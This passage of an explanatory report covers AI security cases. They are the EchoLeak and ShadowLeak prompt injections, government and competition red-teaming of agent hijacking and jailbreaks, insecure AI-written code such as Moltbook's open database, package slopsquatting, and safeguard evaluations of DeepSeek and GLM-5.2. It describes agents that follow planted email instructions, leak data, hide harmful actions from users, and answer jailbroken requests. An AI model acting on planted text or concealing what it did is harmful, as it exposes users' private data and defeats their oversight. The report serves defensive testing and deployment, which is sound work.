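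Before the fix, customers could do little to protect themselves. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the finders' own account, Ravia (2025) knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw. Aim knew of no affected customers either, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft runs the service and was best placed to look for attacks, so outsiders largely have to trust its statement. Victims might not have noticed an attack, because the attacker could also instruct Copilot not to mention the planted email.

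Other products had similar flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that let a planted email make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The agent would have sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have noticed. The flaw was gone by early August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims.

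Microsoft has fixed other leaks in Copilot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 that also scored 9.3. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers another, published in June 2026, which required some user action and which nobody had exploited. Both entries are too brief to show whether the flaws worked like EchoLeak.

### Could Microsoft have found it first?

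Microsoft had an early warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in which a phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim reported EchoLeak.

It is unclear what tests Microsoft ran after that repair. A simple test would not have found EchoLeak, since Aim's team spent about three months examining Copilot and the attack combined several weaknesses. Each safeguard could have passed a separate test against familiar attacks. Finding EchoLeak required a red team with time to attack the whole product, as Microsoft's own red team recommends. The case is therefore weaker evidence of careless testing than New York's chatbot, where ten people asking one question exposed the fault.

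### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in a short post on Ravia's article, attributes EchoLeak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A leak needs all three, so its probability is a product:

P(leak) = P(the model follows planted text) × P(it can reach private data) × P(it can send the data out)

Each factor is the probability that its condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. A better filter lowers the first factor, but an attacker can respond by sending more emails. If any factor is zero, the product is zero no matter how many emails arrive.

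Removing a condition still leaves some risks, and it makes the assistant less useful.

| Condition removed | What an attacker might still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Plant instructions through an employee's stolen account | Summaries of email from customers and suppliers |
| Access to private data | Distort answers about the outside text | Answers based on internal files |
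| A way to send data out | Distort answers, or make the assistant delete files if it has a tool for that | Outside links, images and messages |

A company can remove different conditions in different situations. For example, it could let the assistant read outside email in one mode and internal files in another, but never both together. Reducing a condition also helps, because an assistant that can open only one project folder can leak only what is in that folder.

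### CAISI's hijacking experiments

Researchers can measure the first factor in the product, which depends on the model. In January 2025, the month Aim found EchoLeak, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured it for agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

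CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while working on it, the agent comes across planted instructions for a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests an attacker would not need to know exactly what a victim's agent was doing.

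The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% result showed that Claude resisted known attacks, but it was little evidence of how Claude would handle an attack designed for it.

CAISI also tested how much repeated attempts help an attacker. It used five planted tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt at each task to 80% after 25.

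The increase would have been larger if all the tasks had been equally easy. With a 57% chance on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in 25 would be

1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 1

An average of 80% means that some tasks remained hard, but repeated attempts make success more likely on those too. An attack that works only 2% of the time has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of working at least once in 25 attempts. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since a rare success may do the most damage.

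### The public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, supported by AI developers and US and UK government institutes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) gives the full results. The 464 participants attacked agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer, which is often all that users read. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude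 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who defeats the strongest model may be able to use the same method against many products.

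Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for such attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. An outsider emailing a company would know much less. But the rates average beginners with experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than 8.5%.

### Attack success in 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models resist most of the attacks that worked in earlier rounds. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a single fixed attack against seven models succeeded only 0% to 2.2% of the time on AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used. Subtler attacks in the same experiment, which aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, worked more often.

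Other tests also gave the attacker more chances. VentureBeat reports figures for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, taken from a document Anthropic released with new models in February 2026. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks and revised each attack up to 63 times after it first failed. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to attack seven models at Google DeepMind, in 100 scenarios where the attacker wanted the model to take a harmless action unrelated to its task.

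| Test | With few attempts or a fixed attack | With more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's screen-operating agent, without added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt | 78.6% by the 200th |
| *On Task, Off Track*, subtler attacks | 3.4% to 16.4% on one attempt | 7.5% to 32.4% within three |
| *BrowseSafe++*, seven agents | 0.5% to 4% with the original attack | 31% to 95% within 64 attempts |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts | 34% within 320 |

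Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model in the DeepMind experiment; the other six resisted the attacks in only 1% to 10% of the scenarios. Argon's score depended on the attacker. When two weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, it resisted every scenario for 150 attempts. The 13% comes from attacks by another copy of Argon. A perfect result in a security test may therefore mean only that the attacker was too weak, and attackers will have better models next year.

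These percentages probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters Google puts around its models, and a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a harmful one. In a smaller test with the filters on, a similar attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. Added safeguards also lowered Anthropic's figure at 200 attempts, but only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

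Attackers in these experiments also learn the result of each attempt. Someone who emails a company may hear nothing back, but they can practise on their own copy of the product first.

### What only the deployer can test

A developer can measure how often its model follows planted instructions. It cannot know that a particular customer has left its salary files open to all staff, or that a shared mailbox accepts messages from anyone. A company that uses an assistant like Copilot can check these things itself, without writing a clever attack:

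1. A tester lists everything the assistant can read, which of those sources outsiders can add to, and every way the assistant can send information out.
2. Using an ordinary employee's account, the tester asks for information that this employee should not see, such as salaries or a planned merger. A correct answer means that the permissions are too wide.
3. The tester sends a harmless message about an invented project from an outside address, then asks the assistant about internal projects. If the message appears in the answer, outside text is mixing with internal material.
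4. In an isolated test account with made-up records, the tester tells the assistant to send a record to an outside address that the company controls. The test fails if anything arrives.
5. The company repeats the checks whenever it connects a new data source or tool.

In the fourth step, the tester assumes that an injection has already worked and takes the role of the attacker controlling the assistant. The tester then measures what the attacker would gain. This makes the step useful even if nobody can predict the next attack.

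These checks would not have revealed EchoLeak. The data could leave through a Microsoft service that Copilot's designers had approved for another purpose, and a customer would have had no reason to put that service on the list. Only Microsoft could close that route. But tight permissions would have limited how much data a customer could lose, because Copilot could retrieve only what the employee was allowed to see.

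Developers and security companies have also begun to test complete products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan is running a three-week contest with prizes for hijacking agents in the form customers use. The contest still cannot reproduce each customer's files and permissions.

### What design limits achieve

*Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, reports that the standards agency NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. If so, a company has to plan for a prompt injection to succeed, as David C advises.

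Limits enforced by ordinary software are more reliable than instructions to the model. An instruction never to share confidential files is only more text in the model's input, and an attacker's text may override it. A software permission holds whatever the model writes. If the assistant's account cannot open the payroll folder, no email can make the assistant open it. Software limits can also have faults, as EchoLeak demonstrated, but testers can look for them with established security methods.

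Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant use internal sources by default, include outside material only when the user asks, and get the user's consent before contacting an outside address. They did not test these measures. Consent is probably the weakest, since people who see many requests may start to approve them without reading.

Dziemian and colleagues call for a more thorough separation, in which outside text cannot influence what the agent does next. For example, one part of the system could plan the steps from the user's request alone, while another part, which has no tools, reads the email. A planted instruction would then reach only the part that cannot act on it. The agent would be less flexible, because it could no longer read an email and decide what to do about it.

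Even this separation does not make the answers reliable. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, and 8% of the time when they had to change something in an application. A planted email could still make an assistant give the attacker's bank details as a supplier's. An employee who trusted the answer might then pay the attacker, even though the assistant had leaked nothing and taken no forbidden action.

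## Moltbook: an AI-written website that exposed its users' data

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that launched at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Within days, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. A flaw in AI-written code can be harder to notice than an abusive picture or an absurd answer, because the program may still do everything its owner asked for.

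### The open database

Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a database service popular with people who practice vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI. The site sent every visitor's browser a key for contacting the database. This is normal, because the key is only supposed to identify the project. Row-level security, a set of rules that determine who may read or change each record, protects the data. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had no such rules, so the public key gave full access to the database.

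The researchers found the key within minutes by browsing the site as ordinary visitors and reading the code it sent to their browser. When they then requested a few agents' records without logging in, Moltbook's database returned the agents' secret login keys. A protected database would have returned nothing or an error.

| Exposed data | Amount | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' login keys | About 1.5 million | Take over any agent's account |
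| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Send their owners convincing scam messages |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, and use the OpenAI keys and other credentials that some contained |
| Public posts | All | Rewrite them, for example to plant prompt injections for the agents that read the site |

A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) gives much the same account but mentions the email addresses of only about 6,000 owners. The two figures are compatible because Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a future product, which brings the total to about 35,600. Reuters took its figures from Wiz, so its story does not independently confirm them. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security specialist, found the flaw separately, which is better evidence that it existed.

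The leak was smaller than the figure of 1.5 million keys suggests. Only about 17,000 people owned the agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were already in the database when Wiz counted, about two thirds of the keys belonged to him. The exposed email addresses and private messages are a better measure of the harm to people. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and did not report that anyone had misused it.

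Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook made its first fix 83 minutes later. That fix protected the agents' keys, but the researchers could still edit other people's posts. They then found more exposed tables, including the one with the 29,631 addresses. Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Moltbook only had to add missing access rules, whereas Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak in Copilot.

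The Moltbook team thanked Wiz for its report. Schlicht did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and it is not known what testing he did before launch. O'Reilly, giving an outsider's opinion, told Reuters that the site's popularity "exploded before anyone thought to check whether the database was properly secured". Anyone who tried to read the database without logging in would have found the fault at once, so Moltbook either had no adequate test or ignored the result.

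The AI's share of the blame is less clear. Wiz's cofounder Ami Luttwak called the flaw a classic byproduct of vibe coding, but his company sells protection against such flaws. A human programmer can also forget an access rule. Schlicht said he had supplied the vision for the technical architecture, but nobody outside Moltbook knows whether he asked the AI to secure the database.

Similar faults have since appeared in other AI-built apps. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* that researchers had found 35,578 apps built with Grok that anyone could open without signing in. Some owners may have wanted their apps to be public, so the number of actual leaks is probably smaller. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public applications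 built with AI agents and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, or about six per application, though this average doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better.

### Why code can work and still be insecure

Suppose an online shop asks an AI to write a page where customers can look at their orders. The model writes:

```
def show_order(order_id, customer):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    return order
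```

A customer opens the page for order 1041 and sees the right order, so the feature works. She then changes the number in the page's address to 1042 and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. The program looks up whatever order it receives and never checks whose it is. Two more lines before the return would fix it:

```
    if order.customer != customer:
        return "Not found"
```

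Ordinary tests miss this because they ask whether customers can do what they are supposed to do. If the shop has 1,000 customers with one order each, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ways to pair a customer with an order. Only 1,000 of them are legitimate, and ordinary tests try only those. The flaw affects the other 999,000. A tester needs to try just a few of them:

1. Create two test customers with one order each.
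2. Log in as one customer and open that customer's order. The page should show it.
3. Without logging out, request the other customer's order. The page should refuse.
4. Log out and request both orders. The page should refuse both times.
5. Repeat the steps for every other action on an order, such as changing or cancelling it.

On Moltbook, the fourth step alone would have exposed the fault, and the fifth would have shown that strangers could also rewrite posts.

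### How often AI-written code is insecure

Researchers measure this problem by giving coding agents tasks and running two sets of tests on the programs they write. One set checks whether a program works, and the other checks whether it can be exploited. The most useful score is the share of programs that pass both, because a program that does nothing would still pass the security tests.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI coding agents on 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and had the agents write it again from a description that did not mention the vulnerability. They tested four models, each in three agent programs.

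*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and seven programming languages. It turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, in which six agents had to write a missing function, whole files or a larger part of the project. The instructions never mentioned security, and the agents could not see the tests. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops one of the six models. That model ranked in the middle.

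*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much better result for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which attempted each of 48 tasks five times using the Sonnet 5.5 model.

| Study | Agents | Code that worked | Code that worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, the combination that wrote the most working code | 57.0% | 11.8% |
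| Wu and colleagues | Six agents, the most secure being Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, about 79% of the working solutions (1 − 11.8/57.0) were vulnerable. One agent rewrote the password check in Django, a widely used tool for building websites. Its version accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but it replied faster in some cases, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames existed.

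The gap between 25% and 87% probably comes largely from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard ones, such as vulnerabilities whose fixes had changed many files. So none of these percentages estimates how much AI-written code in ordinary use is insecure. The two larger studies also cannot show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because they chose places where the original code had been vulnerable. The original programmers would have scored zero on their first attempt.

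The studies give better evidence of which flaws agents leave behind. Across the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested, 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors worked and were secure, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal information it shouldn't. Careful programmers routinely check that data fits in memory, and agents have learned to do the same. But nothing in the code shows which customer may see which order. Somebody has to decide that, and the instructions did not include it. Moltbook was missing the same kind of rules.

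Asking a model for secure code helps only partly. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point, and information leaks remained among the flaws that every model prevented least often. For Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a similar request raised the share of code that was both working and secure by 1.2 percentage points but lowered the share that worked by 5.4 points. Even when Zhao and colleagues named the type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

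Running the agent again does not reliably fix the problem either. For six of the 48 tasks, Claude Code produced no working and secure solution in five attempts without the security request. A different model may do better. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents in the study by Wu and colleagues wrote secure, working code, while the best single agent did so for 25.1%. The researchers therefore suggest having a second model review the first one's code, though they did not test this.

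*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes experiments with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In C and C++ projects, every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. A company that tests an agent only on small new programs could therefore overestimate how secure the agent's code will be in an old system.

### Packages that do not exist

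AI-written code can also endanger the person who installs it. Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They download packages, which are pieces of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. Usually the installation just fails, but an attacker can exploit the invented name:

1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the invented names that recur.
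2. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads a malicious package under it.
3. A developer asks a model a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The attacker's code then runs on the developer's computer.

Security specialists call this slopsquatting. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), the main study of invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The overall rate was 19.7%, according to *PackMonitor* (2026), and the models invented 205,474 different names.

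Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models from late 2025 and early 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best models of 2024 were already close to this rate. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, had the second-highest rate at 4.8%, but this was far below the 2024 average for open models. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160, and registering them is free.

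Attackers have made little use of this so far. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had become real packages about six months later. At least one contained malware, but others may have been registered by researchers or by people trying to stop attackers from using the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had removed.

Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have published one under the invented name. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval lowered the rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. A company can protect itself better by letting its coding agents install only packages from an approved list, but developers would then have to wait for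 someone to review each new package.

### Human flaws and machine-checked proofs

People wrote insecure software long before AI did, and AI can now find and repair some of their mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model describe one of Anthropic's software kits in mathematical form. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed changes that fixed real bugs.

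On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published a much larger project, in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could read that much, but a proof-checking program can verify every step.

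The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. This technique, called fuzzing, can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of different 64 MB files alone has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover all possible inputs, so it avoids the uncertainty that remains even after many tests without a crash.

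EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 small test programs, which call the libraries, finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for inputs under 64 MB. The proofs do not cover parts of a library that these programs never reach. They also apply to a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor, so if that model contains a mistake, they might not hold on a real machine.

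Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, point out that a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. Moltbook's database gave strangers the login keys without crashing, so it could have met a specification that only ruled out crashes. A useful proof would have needed a rule that only an agent's owner may read its key, and anyone who thought to write that rule could also have tested it in a minute.

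Builders who do not think to write access rules need safer default settings. Wiz recommends that AI assistants turn on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database. The database then refuses every request until someone writes a rule to allow it. If the builder forgets a rule, users see an empty page instead of other people's data, and an ordinary test of the site will reveal the mistake.

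## DeepSeek and GLM-5.2: models adopted before independent security tests

A company that downloads an AI model and runs it on its own servers also takes on much of the job of testing it. Businesses quickly adopted open-weight models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, before detailed government tests of their security were available. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published results on DeepSeek's models eight months after the R1 model had made them popular, and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a month after its release. DeepSeek's models did badly. GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks well, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack on software.

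### Why businesses choose open weights

Companies are drawn to these models mainly by cost and control. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) explains that companies can run such models on their own hardware, often for much less than closed models such as Claude and GPT. They then don't have to send confidential files to an outside AI company. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agent work for roughly half the running cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model lower, at about the overall level of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

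How much DeepSeek saves depends on the task. In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini did comparable work for about 35% less than DeepSeek's best model. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains that DeepSeek's low list prices did not make up for extra attempts and tool calls. By May 2026, however, CAISI (2026) had found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

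NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one copy can serve a whole company and an automated system can download the same model many times. But DeepSeek V3.1 was also heavily used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, where it received 97.5 million queries in four weeks. Ticong puts that at about 25% more than a comparable US open-weight model received in its first month.

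### Who has to do the testing

Where an open-weight model runs determines who can protect its users.

| Where the model runs | Who can add filters | Who can fix a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, and the deployer within its product | The developer, for all its customers at once |
| Another company's servers | The hosting company and the deployer | The hosting company, for its own customers |
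| The deployer's servers | The deployer | The deployer, for its own copy |

A deployer that runs a model on its own servers does not get any filters the developer runs around its service. It also gets no automatic repairs, because the developer cannot patch a copy that someone has already downloaded (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The deployer has to watch for newly discovered weaknesses and then replace the model or add protection around it. The Air Canada and German clinic rulings suggest that it may also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers.

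Businesses had some early warning about DeepSeek. On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 common jailbreak prompts, according to Fortune (2025). If such prompts worked only 90% of the time, the chance of all 50 succeeding would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But the test covered only jailbreaks, so it did not show whether a planted email could take over an agent. More than a year later, *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (2026) still described public security research on DeepSeek as relatively limited.

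Buyers of GLM-5.2 had even less information. Z.ai published coding results at the release, but CAISI found that it had reported none on agent security or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, and DeepSeek may also have run its own before the independent tests appeared.

### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

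The hijacking tests measured how often an agent followed malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in a simulated environment, so the results show a vulnerability rather than actual harm.

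In tests where the planted instructions asked for two-factor login codes, R1 tried to send the codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models, according to Ticong. With three independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once 75% of the time against R1 (1 − 0.63³) and 12% of the time against the US models (1 − 0.96³). The researchers cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

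In the jailbreak tests, CAISI acted as the model's user and made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, and the US models answered 8%.

Which result matters more depends on the product. An office agent that reads outside email can be hijacked even if every employee is honest. A public chatbot without tools can do little damage if hijacked, but users may jailbreak it to get dangerous instructions under the company's name. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary customers would see harmful output, because they rarely attack the product.

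### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. Some of the tests involved exploits, which are programs that attack software through a flaw in it.

| Test | How CAISI ran it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known hijacking attacks | The best of 31 public attacks, planted in emails, calendar events or documents | No attack succeeded |
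| New hijacking attacks | Software that searched for strong attacks against each model | Withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models |
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Exploit development | Ten tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more than the US models, but fewer than the other Chinese models |

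The test of known attacks was fairly demanding. It combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI picked the strongest attack against that model in one group of scenarios, then measured its success in another. A real attacker could prepare the same way by practising on a downloaded copy of the model.

Still, a model that resists known attacks may fail against new ones written for it, as CAISI had found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for new attacks on GLM-5.2 is therefore better evidence of how well it would resist a capable attacker, but that search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

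The two cyber results don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of request. Many cyber tasks have both honest and criminal uses, so CAISI wrote the 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose. In each, the model received a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes it, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. Security staff do similar work to assess how dangerous a flaw is.

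GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond more to a stated bad purpose than to the dangerous activity, and a criminal can leave the purpose out. Refusing every request for an exploit would stop that criminal, but it would also make the model useless to many defenders. Developers of closed models can check who a customer is before allowing such work, but nobody can make that check when the model runs on a user's own computer.

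Ten tasks are a small sample. If GLM-5.2 refused a share r of such tasks, it would get through ten without refusing with probability (1 − r)¹⁰, and

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.26

So the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%. The real uncertainty is larger, because all ten tasks involved the same part of one browser.

GLM-5.2 was also less skilled at this work than the best US models. It completed 21.4% of the possible steps on the full set of exploit tasks, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with its filters off. More capable open-weight models soon followed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting them.

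### DeepSeek V4

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 covered capability and cost, but not security. That month, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct harmful request, so it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up only of such requests. When the researchers used any of three attacks on the safeguards, it complied 98% to 100% of the time, and its answers were nearly as capable as usual.

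One of the attacks, a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek V3.2, worked on V4 Pro without any changes. FAR.AI estimates that this attack took about 15 minutes of effort. A developer can look for this kind of fault by keeping a list of published attacks and running them all against each new version before release. Either DeepSeek did not run such a test or it released the model despite the result.

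There is less public evidence on hijacking. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models, including a version of DeepSeek V4, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

### Bare models and filtered products

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with US models has a complication. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. It reached the US models through their developers' services and, for the tests of security and safeguards, left on the filters that the public gets. (For the capability tests it used versions of the US models with those filters off, to see what the models could do.)

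This setup shows what a customer gets without doing any further work, but it mixes the effect of the model's training with the effect of the filters. Suppose a model would answer a share m of harmful requests and a filter blocks a share f of those answers. The product then answers

m(1 − f)

of the requests. Without a filter, R1-0528 answered 94%. To bring it down to the 8% of the US models, a filter would need to satisfy

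0.94(1 − f) = 0.08, which gives f ≈ 0.91

A filter that blocked 91% of the harmful answers would close the whole gap. If CAISI left the US filters on in 2025, as it did in 2026, those filters may account for some of the measured difference. The US group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. A separate score for it could have helped show how much training matters, but the announcement gives only one jailbreak figure for the US models.

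A small business that plans to run the download as it is can use CAISI's figures directly. A company that would put its own filter around the model has to test the two together. To judge which developer trains its models more safely, testers would have to compare all the models bare, or all of them behind the same filter. A deployer choosing between models could do both:

1. The tester uses the exact copy that the company will run. Many deployers use compressed copies, which need less memory and can behave differently. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores.
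2. The tester gives every model the product's real instructions and tools, then runs the same attacks with the company's filter off and again with it on.
3. The tester adds honest requests that look suspicious, such as a question about removing malware, and counts how many each setup refuses.
4. The company chooses on the results with the filter on. The results without it show how much protection would disappear if the filter failed.

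A closed model's developer may not let customers switch off its filters, so the comparison without filters will sometimes be incomplete.

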